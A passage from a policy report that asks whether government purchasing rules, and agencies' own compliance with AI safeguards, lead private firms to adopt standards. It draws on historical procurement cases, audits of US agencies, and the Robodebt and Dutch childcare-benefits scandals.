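They favour a third explanation, that the policies solved a coordination problem. Developers don't want to be the first to build green if no local architect knows how, and architects don't want to study for the LEED exam if no developer is asking for LEED buildings. A city that promises to build to the standard gives architects a reason to study, and private developers can then hire them.

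Such a deadlock can exist only if each side responds to the other. That is hard to show, because a third factor, such as a local fashion for green building, could increase both the number of professionals and the number of registrations. Simcoe and Toffel therefore looked for events that should affect one side directly and the other only through it. For the supply of professionals, they used policies in cities 25 to 50 miles away. Half of building sites were more than 28 miles from the office of their architect or main contractor, so a distant city's policy could easily change what local architects knew but should matter less to a local developer. For private registrations, they used the amount of new construction.

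Developers and accredited professionals did respond to each other. Each private registration led to about three more accredited professionals in the same city. When the number of professionals nearby grew by a factor of about 2.7, a city gained roughly 0.56 more private registrations by 2008. Simcoe and Toffel acknowledge that a deadlock would require these responses, but that they don't prove there was one. They also have to assume that distant policies had no direct influence on developers, some of whom may have worked across the whole region.

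This is the supplier channel at work, and a private developer could benefit from it without ever reading the city's rules.

Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying their findings too widely. Governments account for 26 percent of US spending on maintenance and repair construction, so they are unusually large customers. Developers also had their own reasons to choose LEED. Other researchers had found that certified buildings rented for 3 to 5 percent more, while the extra design work and paperwork cost about $30,000 for a typical project, not counting any costlier materials. And LEED was just becoming the leading standard when the cities adopted it. Simcoe and Toffel would expect a purchasing rule to have less effect where government buys only a small share, the standard brings few direct benefits, or the technology and its standards are already mature.

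They also counted registrations rather than energy savings. Engineering studies suggest that certified buildings use less energy on average, but some observers doubt that all of them do. A purchasing rule can spread a certificate faster than the result it is meant to represent. It can also hold back the best suppliers, because a vendor that would have gone further may do just enough to qualify for a public contract.

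### Energy Star computers

In April 1993 President Clinton gave federal agencies 180 days to start buying only computers, monitors and printers that met the requirements of Energy Star, the Environmental Protection Agency's label for efficient equipment. Agency heads could grant exceptions. *Requiring Agencies To Purchase Energy Efficient Computer Equipment* (Federal Register, 1993) described the government as "the largest purchaser of computer equipment in the world" and therefore able to speed up the move to efficient machines.

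Conditions favoured wider adoption. Laptop makers were already developing ways to save power to extend battery life, and desktop makers could use similar methods. Private customers got lower electricity bills from a computer that otherwise worked the same, so vendors had little reason to make a separate, less efficient version for them. The label later became common on office equipment.

But the order was not the only cause. *Energy Star Computers* describes how the agency had already launched a voluntary scheme in which manufacturers agreed to improve their machines in return for using the logo. The scheme and the order came so close together that their effects are hard to separate. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 later made efficient purchasing a statutory duty, but only for agencies. According to *Product Purchasing and Computer Power Management for Federal Agencies*, the act requires them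 to buy Energy Star products or others that the government has designated as efficient.

### Airbags, which needed a rule as well

In 1981 the Reagan administration cancelled a rule that would have required cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. Raymond Peck, the road safety chief who made the decision, still believed that airbags saved lives. According to *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005), he worked out a plan with Ford for GSA to buy 5,000 compact cars with driver-side airbags. Albaum had sat on the board of an insurers' institute that campaigned for airbags, so he isn't a neutral source. GAO's *Status of Two Department of Transportation Air Bag Projects* (1984) put the extra cost at about $1,050 a car, or a little over $5 million in all.

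The purchase was meant to show how airbags performed and to influence private buyers. GAO thought the fleet was too small to show statistically how many injuries airbags prevented, but expected it to show whether they were reliable and whether drivers accepted them. When the first cars arrived, the transportation secretary, Elizabeth Dole, said she hoped the purchase would "encourage private businesses to follow suit" (Dole (1985), in *Delivery of Ford Airbag Cars*).

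The government eventually bought 6,800 of the cars and fitted airbags to 539 police cars. Roberts (1989), in *Crash Experience of Government Sponsored Air Bag Vehicles Through March 31, 1989*, counted 167 crashes in which the airbags inflated, with no severe or critical injuries. Two airbags had gone off in parked, empty cars, and engineers changed both designs to prevent it from happening again.

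Private buyers were slow to follow. Some insurers put the cars in their own fleets, but insurers have more reason than most buyers to prevent injuries. Albaum reports that by February 1987 Ford had sold only 749 cars with the airbag option, which cost $815. Many dealers seemed to dislike the option, partly because they had to special-order the cars.

By then Dole had also issued a new rule requiring automatic protection in a growing share of each manufacturer's cars from the 1987 model year, and in all of them by the 1990 model year. Manufacturers could choose automatic belts, which were cheaper, but Dole gave them extra credit for airbags. In the 1990 model year, 27 percent of new cars had a driver's airbag. In March 1990, two Chryslers with airbags collided head-on in Virginia and both drivers walked away. Chrysler advertised the crash heavily on television. By the 1994 model year, 91 percent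 of car models had airbags.

Congress had meanwhile passed a 1991 law requiring airbags on both the driver and passenger sides of every new car built from September 1997 (Abeles, Burke and colleagues, 2004, *Automaker Response to Passive Restraint Regulation*). Customers wanted airbags before that deadline, and manufacturers in northern Europe fitted them without any legal requirement.

The purchase probably mattered most because it helped the technology survive after 1981, when manufacturers were planning to use belts and the airbag industry had almost no customers. It did little to persuade private drivers, who came to accept airbags after the rule had forced manufacturers to install some kind of restraint and survivors' stories had appeared in the news.

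A government fleet also can't reveal every danger. Passenger-side airbags later injured and killed some children and small adults. Ford had worried about this risk to children in the early 1980s, but the federal cars had airbags only for the driver, so even years of good results couldn't show whether passenger airbags endangered children.

### Fleets that could burn ethanol

Flex-fuel vehicles run on ordinary gasoline or on E85, which is 85 percent ethanol. US laws required many government fleets to buy them or other alternative-fuel vehicles, partly to help private drivers. If enough public vehicles needed E85, filling stations would sell it, and private drivers would have a reason to buy flex-fuel cars.

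*Building out alternative fuel retail infrastructure* (Corts 2010) tested the first step, whether government fleets of flex-fuel vehicles led more stations to sell E85. It covered six Midwestern states with more than 60 percent of the country's E85 stations. Across 567 counties, a county had one more station selling E85 for every 100 to 170 flex-fuel vehicles in government fleets, according to Corts's summary in Resources, *Flex-Fuel Vehicles and Alternative Fuel Infrastructure*. The result held after he corrected for the possibility that officials had put their vehicles where E85 was already sold.

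Corts couldn't show the second step, that more stations led private drivers to buy more flex-fuel cars. Drivers had little reason to care about E85, since it contains less energy per litre than gasoline. In Minnesota in the years up to 2006, it almost always cost more after adjusting for that difference.

Many public vehicles didn't use alternative fuel either. Auto Rental News (2008), citing a Washington Post analysis, reported that more than 92 percent of the fuel in the federal alternative-fuel fleet was still standard gasoline. Agencies had sent many vehicles to places hundreds of miles from a suitable station. In 2015 the government exempted more than 55,000 federal flex-fuel vehicles from having to use alternative fuel, according to Clean Cities, an Energy Department programme. Agencies could get this waiver if the nearest E85 station was more than five miles or 15 minutes away.

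Even so, this was an easy case for a purchasing rule. Flex-fuel models usually cost the same as ordinary ones and could run on gasoline until E85 became available. Corts contrasts them with natural-gas buses, for which cities often build private fuelling depots. The public can't use those depots, so the cities' demand doesn't help other drivers.

### Cloud security

FedRAMP, which uses outside assessors to examine cloud services, began in 2011. It was meant to keep vendors and agencies from repeating the same review for every contract. Whether private customers benefit depends largely on which version of a service the vendor submits.

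A vendor that stays in the public market can sell one shared product to all its customers or offer a separate version, and Amazon did both. It got its ordinary US cloud regions approved at the programme's moderate level, so a bank that rents servers there uses a service that the assessors examined. For the high level, it submitted GovCloud, a separate set of data centres for government and other customers with strict requirements.

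Congress wrote FedRAMP into law in 2022, but the law covers what agencies use and places no duty on private buyers. No well-known study does for FedRAMP what Simcoe and Toffel did for LEED, so how much safer it has made private companies is a matter of judgement.

### The networking standard that lost to the internet

In the 1980s, computers from different manufacturers often couldn't exchange data. An international effort called Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) tried to solve this with a common set of protocols, the rules computers follow to communicate. The US government selected some of the protocols for its own standard, GOSIP, and from August 1990 agencies had to specify it when they bought new network products or made major upgrades.

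The government expected agencies' demand for OSI products to create the supply and move the whole market to OSI. *GOSIP Overview*, a government-sponsored guide from about 1991, called the government the largest single purchaser of networking components and predicted that vendors would shift to OSI to win its business. The guide also announced the retirement of TCP/IP, the protocols on which the internet runs. Yet it admitted that there was "only a smattering" of certified OSI products and that those available were immature.

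TCP/IP already worked, and many vendors sold it. NIST, which maintained the GOSIP standard, acknowledged that companies offered fewer products for OSI than for the internet protocols. A private company that chose OSI would also have had fewer others to connect to, which would have made its network less useful.

The rule also had a gap, because agencies had to buy GOSIP products but could keep using others, according to a history quoted in Purvy (2022), *GOSIP & compliance*. Many network administrators kept running TCP/IP. Like the flex-fuel vehicles running on gasoline, these purchases satisfied the rule without giving anyone much experience of the standard.

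By January 1994 a federal panel was reconsidering the GOSIP policy because use of TCP/IP had kept growing. Bradner (1994), in *Not Just GOSIP Anymore*, wrote that the people who had to make networks work had long been "voting with their designs". He was hardly neutral, since he helped run the body that developed internet standards, but the panel came to a similar view. It concluded that no single set of protocols met all of the government's needs, and advised agencies to consider cost, existing equipment and what the market offered (NIST's *Availability of Report of the Federal Internetworking Requirements Panel* (1994)). In May 1995 the government dropped the requirement to specify GOSIP (NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (1995)).

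Despite GOSIP's failure, the US government did influence networking. The Pentagon had paid for much of the early work on TCP/IP and tested it in daily use on its own network for years. With GOSIP, the government was instead trying to establish the OSI protocols by requiring agencies to buy products that supported them.

At least ten countries had their own versions of GOSIP, and some of these used different methods for moving data between networks. This made the task harder because vendors faced several official standards instead of one.

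### The Clipper chip

The Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip in April 1993, the same month as the Energy Star order. The National Security Agency had designed the chip to encrypt telephone calls while still letting investigators listen. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and officials with legal authority for a wiretap could obtain both halves. The administration made Clipper a voluntary federal standard in 1994. It also ordered from AT&T several thousand telephone devices containing the chip, hoping that government demand would help establish them in the private market.

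Private buyers had good reasons to refuse. Other products could encrypt their calls without giving the government a key, and a company with foreign customers would have struggled to sell them a device that American officials could unlock. The encryption method was secret, so outside experts couldn't examine it freely. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could defeat the part that gave investigators access and still keep the encryption. Few private customers bought the devices, and the administration moved on to other proposals.

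### What separated the successes from the failures

The table compares the cases. Some entries are judgements, especially those on benefits, and government's share isn't measured in the same way throughout.

| Case | Government's share | Cost to private buyers | Benefit to private buyers | Maturity of the standard | Did law follow? | Did private buyers follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEED | 26% of US repair and maintenance construction | About $30,000 a project, plus any building costs | Higher rents, possible energy savings | Usable and becoming dominant | Yes, a statewide green building policy in 2009 | Yes |
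| Energy Star computers | Largest single buyer | Low | Lower electricity bills | New label, existing technology | Only for agencies | Probably |
| Airbags | About 0.05% of new cars in 1985 | $815 as an option | Protection in a crash | Worked for drivers, but rare | Yes, a rule in 1984 and a mandate in 1991 | Few at first, nearly all later |
| Flex-fuel vehicles | Large among early E85 users | Little for the car, often more for the fuel | Small | Cars ready, fuel scarce | No duty on private drivers | Stations did, drivers unclear |
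| FedRAMP | Small | Low where the product is shared | A security review by outsiders | Built on existing security controls | Only for agencies | Partly |
| GOSIP | Largest single buyer | Conversion, and fewer networks to join | Little beyond TCP/IP | Few mature products | No | No |
| Clipper | Main early customer | Government access to calls | Encryption, also available elsewhere | New and secret | No | No |

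The government's share of a market doesn't explain which standards spread to private buyers. The government was the largest buyer of both computers and network equipment, but private customers accepted Energy Star and ignored GOSIP. A large share may still help, as Simcoe and Toffel think it did in construction, but it couldn't make private buyers want a standard that was worse for them than the alternative.

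The clearest difference between the standards that spread and those that failed is whether the private buyer gained. LEED raised rents, Energy Star cut bills and airbags protected the people in the car. Clipper's special feature mainly served investigators, and much of ethanol's benefit was supposed to go to the country as a whole. Firms may therefore not copy all of the government's safeguards for AI. An appeals process, for example, mainly helps applicants a bank has rejected. Unless appeals also save the bank money or legal trouble, they more closely resemble the standards that private buyers declined.

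Timing also matters. Simcoe and Toffel's warning about mature markets is that a purchasing rule adds less once everyone already uses a standard. But the standard has to work before government requires it, and GOSIP largely didn't. LEED and airbags were at a useful stage in between, when people could already build or buy them but few did.

Law helped in at least the case of airbags, which spread quickly only after a rule required some form of automatic protection. California's statewide policy came after private developers had begun to adopt LEED, so it can't explain the results up to 2008, although some developers may have anticipated it.

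Seven cases are too few to establish any of this firmly. Only the studies of LEED and ethanol stations had a proper comparison group. The other cases are well known partly because they ended in clear success or failure, and many ordinary purchasing rules may have had no visible effect on anyone. The conditions also tend to occur together. GOSIP was immature, was costly to adopt and faced a strong rival, so its failure doesn't show which of these mattered most.

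The benefit to private buyers is also easier to recognise in hindsight. Ford's sales in February 1987 suggest that drivers didn't think an airbag was worth $815, but three years later carmakers were using airbags to compete for customers.

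## Whether public agencies keep to their own rules on AI

Public agencies' AI rules could fail to set an example for private firms, as GOSIP did. Agencies bought the networking products that GOSIP required but often kept using the internet protocols. If agencies publish AI safeguards and then skip them, a bank that copies what agencies do will skip them too.

### The American deadline of April 2026

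Vought's rules gave federal agencies until 3 April 2026 to apply the minimum practices to their high-impact AI or stop using it. There seems to be no official count of how many uses met the requirement. The best evidence is the inventories that agencies publish. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found more than 3,600 uses at 41 agencies in the 2025 inventories, 69 percent more than a year earlier. Some of the increase came from better reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425 mainly because it started listing research projects, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Of the more than 3,600 uses, agencies classed 445 as high-impact.

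FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done by the deadline and reported the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The table shows some of those results alongside the number of high-impact uses in AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a third-party tally of the 2025 inventories.

| Agency | High-impact uses in 2025 | What it had done by shortly after the deadline |
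|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 215 | Reported on every safeguard for its 90 deployed uses; retired or withdrew four others |
| Justice | 114 | No public update |
| Homeland Security | 55 | No public update |
| Energy | 29 | Removed the high-impact label from two deployed uses |
| State | 3 | Retired one; gave no information on appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 2 | Removed the label from one; had not met all requirements for its one deployed use |
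| NASA | 1 | Had not finished its monitoring plan or independent review |

The Department of Veterans Affairs did best. It has more high-impact uses than any other agency, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams, and it took four uses out of service, as intended under the rules. But the department reported this itself, and agencies can overstate their compliance. A NASA spokesperson said the agency's one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but NASA's inventory showed that two of them were unfinished.

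Justice and Homeland Security together account for 38 percent of all high-impact uses. One such use is Mobile Fortify, an app that lets Homeland Security agents photograph someone and check their identity against a database. Homeland Security had been partly shut down for more than 50 days, but agencies had known about the deadline for a year, and the Biden administration had set similar requirements in March 2024. Both departments may have done the tests without publishing anything, which would mean they complied with part of the rules but gave firms nothing to copy.

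Brookings found that more than 85 percent of deployed high-impact uses across the government lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Of the 445 uses, AI Analytics counted only 16 with an established appeal process and 45 with completed testing. Those two figures probably make agencies look worse than they are, because many of the 445 uses weren't in operation and a blank entry means only that the agency didn't answer. The tally may also leave out what Veterans Affairs added in April.

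### Few waivers and many exclusions

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to report any waivers they grant from the minimum practices. FedScoop found hardly any. The one example it gave was a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The Energy Department had waived independent review for the tool, though it did not class it as high-impact.

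Agencies also had an easier way to avoid the requirements, so this may not mean they were meeting them. They decided that 110 uses on the list of presumed high-impact AI were not high-impact, about one for every four that kept the label. Many said that the AI wasn't the "principal basis" for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policy, told FedScoop that this is hard to judge, and that it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision at all. Canada's directive uses roughly that test.

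Some exclusions are reasonable. One of the two uses that the Energy Department relabelled was Microsoft 365 Copilot, a general office assistant. Others are more worrying. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that agencies had dropped the stricter label from 32 of them, including nine that the Justice Department used for law enforcement. One of these nine helps to triage threats at FBI field offices. Agencies kept the label on 175 others, so they haven't abandoned the category. But outsiders often can't check the decisions, because the entries contain so little detail. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Justice Department described the output of one FBI tool only as "text".

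### What auditors found

Agencies' inventories are self-reported, but GAO, Congress's auditor, can request documents and interview staff, and it has found problems for years. In December 2023, GAO reported that 10 of 23 agencies had met all the AI requirements that applied to them, 12 had met only some, and one was exempt.

GAO's most detailed recent audit looks at the IRS, the tax agency. *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026) found faults in 62 entries in the agency's internal inventory of June 2025. More than a quarter of uses had no stated benefit. One entry covered a model the IRS had built to choose tax returns for research audits, but two other units were now using it to choose people to audit for underpaying. GAO wanted separate entries because a new use can bring new risks. IRS officials disagreed because they thought all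 three uses had a similar goal.

The IRS's inventory also left out the AI that ID.me, a contractor, used to verify taxpayers' identities, including its biometric checks, until GAO pointed this out. Officials responsible for missing tools said they hadn't realised the rules covered AI obtained through a contract. This is the kind of government AI that banks are most likely to use too, so omitting it makes the inventory much less useful to them.

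Staff cuts made the problems worse. One IRS research group lost 63 people who had worked on AI at least part of the time. In early 2025 the agency stopped checking the quality of inventory entries because the team responsible had shrunk. The IRS has since agreed to all eight of GAO's recommendations, and its February 2026 policy brought back expert review of high-impact uses.

The Small Business Administration published its first inventory of AI uses in March 2026, although the requirement dates from 2020. According to FedScoop, the agency had used machine learning since 2021 to look for fraud in pandemic loans, and had an internal list of 21 AI uses in 2024. Officials told GAO that they couldn't work out why nobody had published an inventory, because the responsible staff had changed and left too few records (GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting*). The agency has paused its use of AI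 except for seven pilot or pre-pilot projects. The pause is cautious, but other organisations will learn little from it unless the agency publishes what the pilots find.

The Pentagon, which reports its AI separately from the civilian inventory, had 378 AI uses in February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. At the time, its office overseeing responsible use had filled only three of its 10 posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). In October, an IT official at the Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). The department lists only four high-impact uses, so the remark may mostly concern AI for which the rules don't require human oversight. Even so, it sets a poor example for banks, which are supposed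 to learn from the government how to supervise AI.

### Publication in Britain, Canada and Australia

In 2021, Britain created the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template on which public bodies explain what an algorithmic tool does, why they use it and how it affects decisions. The government said in February 2024 that departments would have to use the standard. That November, the Guardian reported that no Whitehall department had registered a tool since the announcement.

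Publication then sped up. By May 2025, central government bodies had added 26 records in a few months, and devolved and local bodies had added another 10 (Data in Government (2025)). *Designing transparency for government AI* gives a total of 125 records in 2026, and Tesseract Academy's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI* gives an undated count of 136 records from 73 public bodies.

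The Government Digital Service, which runs the scheme, says that by the end of 2025 departments had published a record for every relevant tool they had identified by that March. It calls the result "a full picture" of central government services. That overstates the coverage, because the target left out arm's-length bodies (public organisations that operate at some distance from ministers) and any tool found after March, and it relied on departments to identify their own tools. Still, Britain set a deadline and met it, and firms can read the records.

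In April 2024, researchers led by Joanna Redden at Western University published a register of 303 automated tools that Canadian public bodies had used or tried. At the time, the website where federal departments must publish their impact assessments had only 18 assessments. Some of the 303 tools didn't need one because they belonged to other levels of government, were too old for the directive that requires assessments or didn't affect decisions about clients. The federal government's own register listed about 400 AI systems when it opened in November 2025. To calculate a compliance rate, someone would need to know how many of those systems require an assessment.

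Australia's agencies have had to publish statements on their use of AI since February 2025. A year later, researchers led from the University of Sydney found that many of the statements were hard to find or contained little useful information (ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026)). The Department of Social Services has since expanded its statement. APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services*, which uses AI to summarise changes in these statements, reports that the department listed most of the policy's requirements as "In development", with due dates up to December 2026. The department hadn't broken a rule, because those dates hadn't passed, but it has more reason than most to meet the requirements early because it was one of the two departments behind Robodebt.

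### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly been overpaid. The government approved it in 2015 and expanded it in 2016. Officials had previously investigated about 20,000 cases a year by hand, but after automating the process, the government sent as many as 20,000 letters a week.

The system compared the income people had reported while on benefits with their annual income in tax records. Benefits depended on what someone earned each fortnight, which the tax records didn't show. If a person couldn't supply old payslips or didn't reply, the system divided the annual figure by 26 and assumed they had earned that amount every fortnight.

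Suppose that a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. She truthfully reported no income while on benefits. Her annual income was A$26,000, so the system assumed

26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

throughout the year. It then concluded that she had hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight she was on benefits, and billed her for money she didn't owe.

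Averaging was simple arithmetic, but in late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that it might not be consistent with the law. The proposal still went to cabinet without a clear warning that it needed new legislation. In 2017 a member of an administrative tribunal ruled several times that averaging couldn't prove a debt. The government didn't appeal, but it kept using the method. The tribunal didn't publish decisions of that kind, so other people with the same problem couldn't easily learn of them.

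The government gave up the method in November 2019, when it conceded a case in the Federal Court. By then it had claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, reported in July 2023 that Robodebt had been "neither fair nor legal".

Robodebt wasn't AI in the modern sense, so an AI policy alone might not have covered it. Another assessment form might not have stopped officials who went ahead despite the legal advice they already had. Someone outside the two departments needed to see that advice and have the power to act on it. The royal commission recommended a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to monitor and audit them, and the government accepted both in principle. Australia also amended its Privacy Act in 2024 so that, from 10 December 2026, public bodies and larger companies must disclose in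 their privacy policies when they use computer programs to make certain important decisions.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefits in advance and checked later whether parents qualified. From 2013, it used a statistical model trained on past applications to score new ones for the risk of error or fraud. Officials then checked the applications with the highest scores. The model was much simpler than today's AI, and it didn't decide who had to repay.

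One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was Dutch. The country's data protection authority ruled in July 2020 that using this indicator was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials who checked applications were not told why the model had given an application a high score. An official who knows only that someone is "high-risk" may go looking for a reason for the score.

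The repayment rule caused much of the harm. If parents couldn't prove that they had paid their full share of a year's childcare costs, the authority could demand back the whole year's benefit. A family that had received €10,000 might owe all of it for failing to document a payment of €200. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019. Fraud teams also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected the agency that had arranged the parents' childcare. Many of the scandal's victims may therefore not have been picked by the model.

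The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. A parliamentary inquiry called their treatment an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned a month later. The Netherlands then introduced a human rights assessment for algorithms, opened a public algorithm register in 2022, and gave the data protection authority a coordinating role in supervising algorithms.

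In both countries, officials treated a crude signal as evidence of wrongdoing and made the accused disprove it. A working appeal process could have limited the damage in either case, but fewer American agencies report having one than any other safeguard.

### Whether private firms do better

Defenders of government can reply that we know about these failures because they were public, while private companies may make similar mistakes that nobody hears about. The American drugstore chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. The Federal Trade Commission said in 2023 that the system had produced thousands of false matches, that the company hadn't tested its accuracy before using it, and that employees had been told not to tell customers about it. Rite Aid had no duty to list the system in a public inventory, which a federal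 agency would now have to do.

The reply is partly right, but agencies did not volunteer the facts about Robodebt or the Dutch scandal. Victims, lawyers, journalists and members of parliament forced the facts out over several years. The Dutch authority gave some parents files with most of the text blacked out. Governments do face outsiders with a right to demand answers, which companies often do not.

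Outside reviewers don't always get the records they need. GAO reviewed how the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had gained access to data at six agencies. It couldn't establish how much the team could see, because agencies withheld records and two of them disputed GAO's authority to investigate (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says*). The review covered access to data rather than AI, but the AI inventories also omit anything the team deployed.

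No well-known study compares agencies and firms on the same safeguards. The nearest private counterpart to the federal inventories is a New York City law that requires employers using certain automated hiring tools to publish an independent bias audit. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and reported in 2024 that only 18 had posted one. Some of the other 373 may have had no audit to post, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool. Federal agencies similarly decide whether AI is the principal basis for a decision.

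By that rough comparison, agencies are no worse than firms at publishing what a rule requires, and may be better. But the argument that firms will follow agencies' example holds only if agencies are clearly better, since otherwise firms have no reason to follow them.

### How much of the argument from example survives

Budget cuts can put an agency under much the same pressure as competition puts on a firm, and safeguards that need staff are easy to cut. The IRS has no rivals, yet it stopped checking its inventory when it lost staff. This weakens the argument's assumption that agencies have time to be careful because no rival will take their clients.

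Agencies can still set an example in particular cases. A hospital could learn from how Veterans Affairs tests a tool that reads breast exams, if the department published the details. But Friedler told FedScoop that the department's 2025 entries included less about managing risk than its 2024 entries. Agencies may not record such lessons for their own use either. In *Agencies Should Collect and Apply Lessons Learned to Improve Future Procurements* (2026), GAO urged them to start collecting lessons from AI purchases.

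The evidence supports a narrower claim than Krzypkowska's. Governments have written rules that firms could use, and some agencies follow them, but agencies are currently a poor model for a bank. Public failures have probably been more instructive than public caution, mainly because inquiries explained in detail what went wrong.

Better data could change this judgement. For each high-impact use, the US government could publish whether the agency had met, waived or missed each practice at the deadline. It could also give each use an identifier that stays the same from year to year, so that readers can see when an agency relabels it. GAO could then check a random sample against the agencies' own files.

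To compare agencies with firms, researchers would need a system both use, such as the Socure identity model. They could ask GSA and several banks whether each tested it on its own applicants before launch, how often it rejects genuine people, how many of those people ask for a review, and how many of those reviews succeed. GSA should already have some of this information if it treats the identity check as high-impact, but the banks would have to volunteer theirs.

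## How much bargaining power public buyers of AI have

If a public agency persuaded an AI vendor to improve its software, a bank that uses the same software could benefit, even if the agency neglected its own safeguards. The agency's ability to persuade the vendor depends largely on how much the vendor wants its business. AI vendors clearly want government customers, but the largest vendors earn most of their money elsewhere, and small public buyers often struggle to get even basic information.

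### Government's share of AI revenue

Anthropic gets less than 1 percent of its annual revenue from contracts with government agencies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). This figure, the clearest on the question, comes from what the company had to tell investors before it sold shares to the public in late 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s $2trn IPO is priced below what AI stocks already fetch* puts the company's disclosed revenue at $47 billion. If both figures cover the same period, which they may not, government contracts are worth less than $470 million a year and other customers pay more than $46 billion.

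Anthropic's share may be unusually low because in February 2026 the president ordered federal agencies to stop using its models (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). The share may also leave out agencies that buy Claude through a reseller and contractors that use it for government work.

There seems to be no official figure for government's share of all AI revenue, and one would be hard to compile because so much AI is bundled with other software. But the discounts agencies receive allow a rough estimate for office chatbots. GSA, which negotiates software deals for the whole federal government under a programme called OneGov, says its AI agreements have saved about $1.4 billion and given roughly 3.5 million federal employees access to AI tools. Agencies paid almost nothing under the early deals, so the savings should be close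 to the full price of what they received, though they would surely have bought less at that price.

OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) gives another way to estimate it. More than one million government employees had access to ChatGPT in September 2026, and the normal licence fee is $15 per user per month, before usage charges. The table compares these amounts with Anthropic's $47 billion, which is included only to show the size of one large vendor.

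| Public spending, actual or at full price | Amount | Compared with $47 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's government contracts | Under $470 million a year | Under 1% |
| Licences for one million government ChatGPT users | $180 million a year | 0.4% |
| Federal savings on AI from all OneGov vendors | $1.4 billion in total | 3% |
| Licences for all 23 million US public employees | $4.1 billion a year | 9% |

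Only the first row shows money that a vendor receives. The last row shows what government could be worth if every public employee had a paid licence, and a vendor might well change its product for a customer of that size. OpenAI has waived the fee until the end of 2028.

Government can be one of an AI company's largest customers while providing a small share of its revenue, because private revenue comes from many separate companies. A contract worth a few hundred million dollars could be among Anthropic's largest. But if accepting a government's condition cost Anthropic more than about 1 percent of its private revenue, the company would lose more than all its government contracts bring in.

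The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use shows that a vendor can afford to refuse a public buyer's demands. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic took it to court. Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, expected the company to immediately lose more than $150 million a year in existing and anticipated defence contracts, according to Republic World's *Anthropic Executives Say Pentagon Blacklisting Could Hit Billions in Sales, Harm Reputation*. That is about 0.3 percent of $47 billion in annual revenue, although Anthropic's revenue was probably smaller at the time.

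Anthropic's executives had more to fear from the effect on private customers. One executive, Krishna Rao, said the company could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and others that depend on the Pentagon. The government could therefore put far more revenue at risk than it paid Anthropic directly. But it used a national security power, which a benefits agency can't use to get a decision log.

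Vendors with other government business may be easier to influence. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, told its investors that good relations with US agencies were critical to the company. An agency that buys little AI from xAI might still have some influence over the company because the government also buys rocket launches from SpaceX.

A buyer can also threaten to leave. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* that by June 2026 the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. But switching gives a buyer leverage only if a rival will agree to what the first vendor refused. For example, an agency that wants a description of a model's training data gains nothing by switching if no vendor will provide one.

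### Starting from the vendor's terms

Federal purchasing rules also weaken agencies' position. In the 1990s Congress wanted agencies to buy more ordinary commercial products, because the government's special requirements raised prices and put companies off. Under Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchases, agencies must buy commercial software under the licence the vendor normally offers the public, unless that licence conflicts with federal law or doesn't meet their needs. Contracting officers have traditionally needed a waiver to include a term that conflicts with customary commercial practice.

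Suppose an agency wants its vendor to keep a log of every decision, and the vendor's standard licence doesn't mention logs. The agency can ask for one, and it has a good argument if it can't complete its impact assessment without the log. But the agency's officer has to make that argument to colleagues as well as to the vendor, often with a deadline approaching. If banks already demanded such logs, the agency could simply point to what other customers get.

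Under these rules, public buyers partly follow private ones. That may be sensible for word processors, but it weakens the hope that agencies will set the standard. Vendors also resist when the government tries to write its own terms. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had major objections to GSA's revised AI clause in August 2026 (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

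### What a customer can demand for a dollar

GSA (2025) announced in August 2025 that OpenAI would offer ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency. Google charged $0.47 per agency for a year of Gemini for Government, then extended the deal when it expired in November 2026 (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). Laura Stanton, who leads GSA's purchasing service, says agencies wanted to try the technology before committing to a lengthy purchase.

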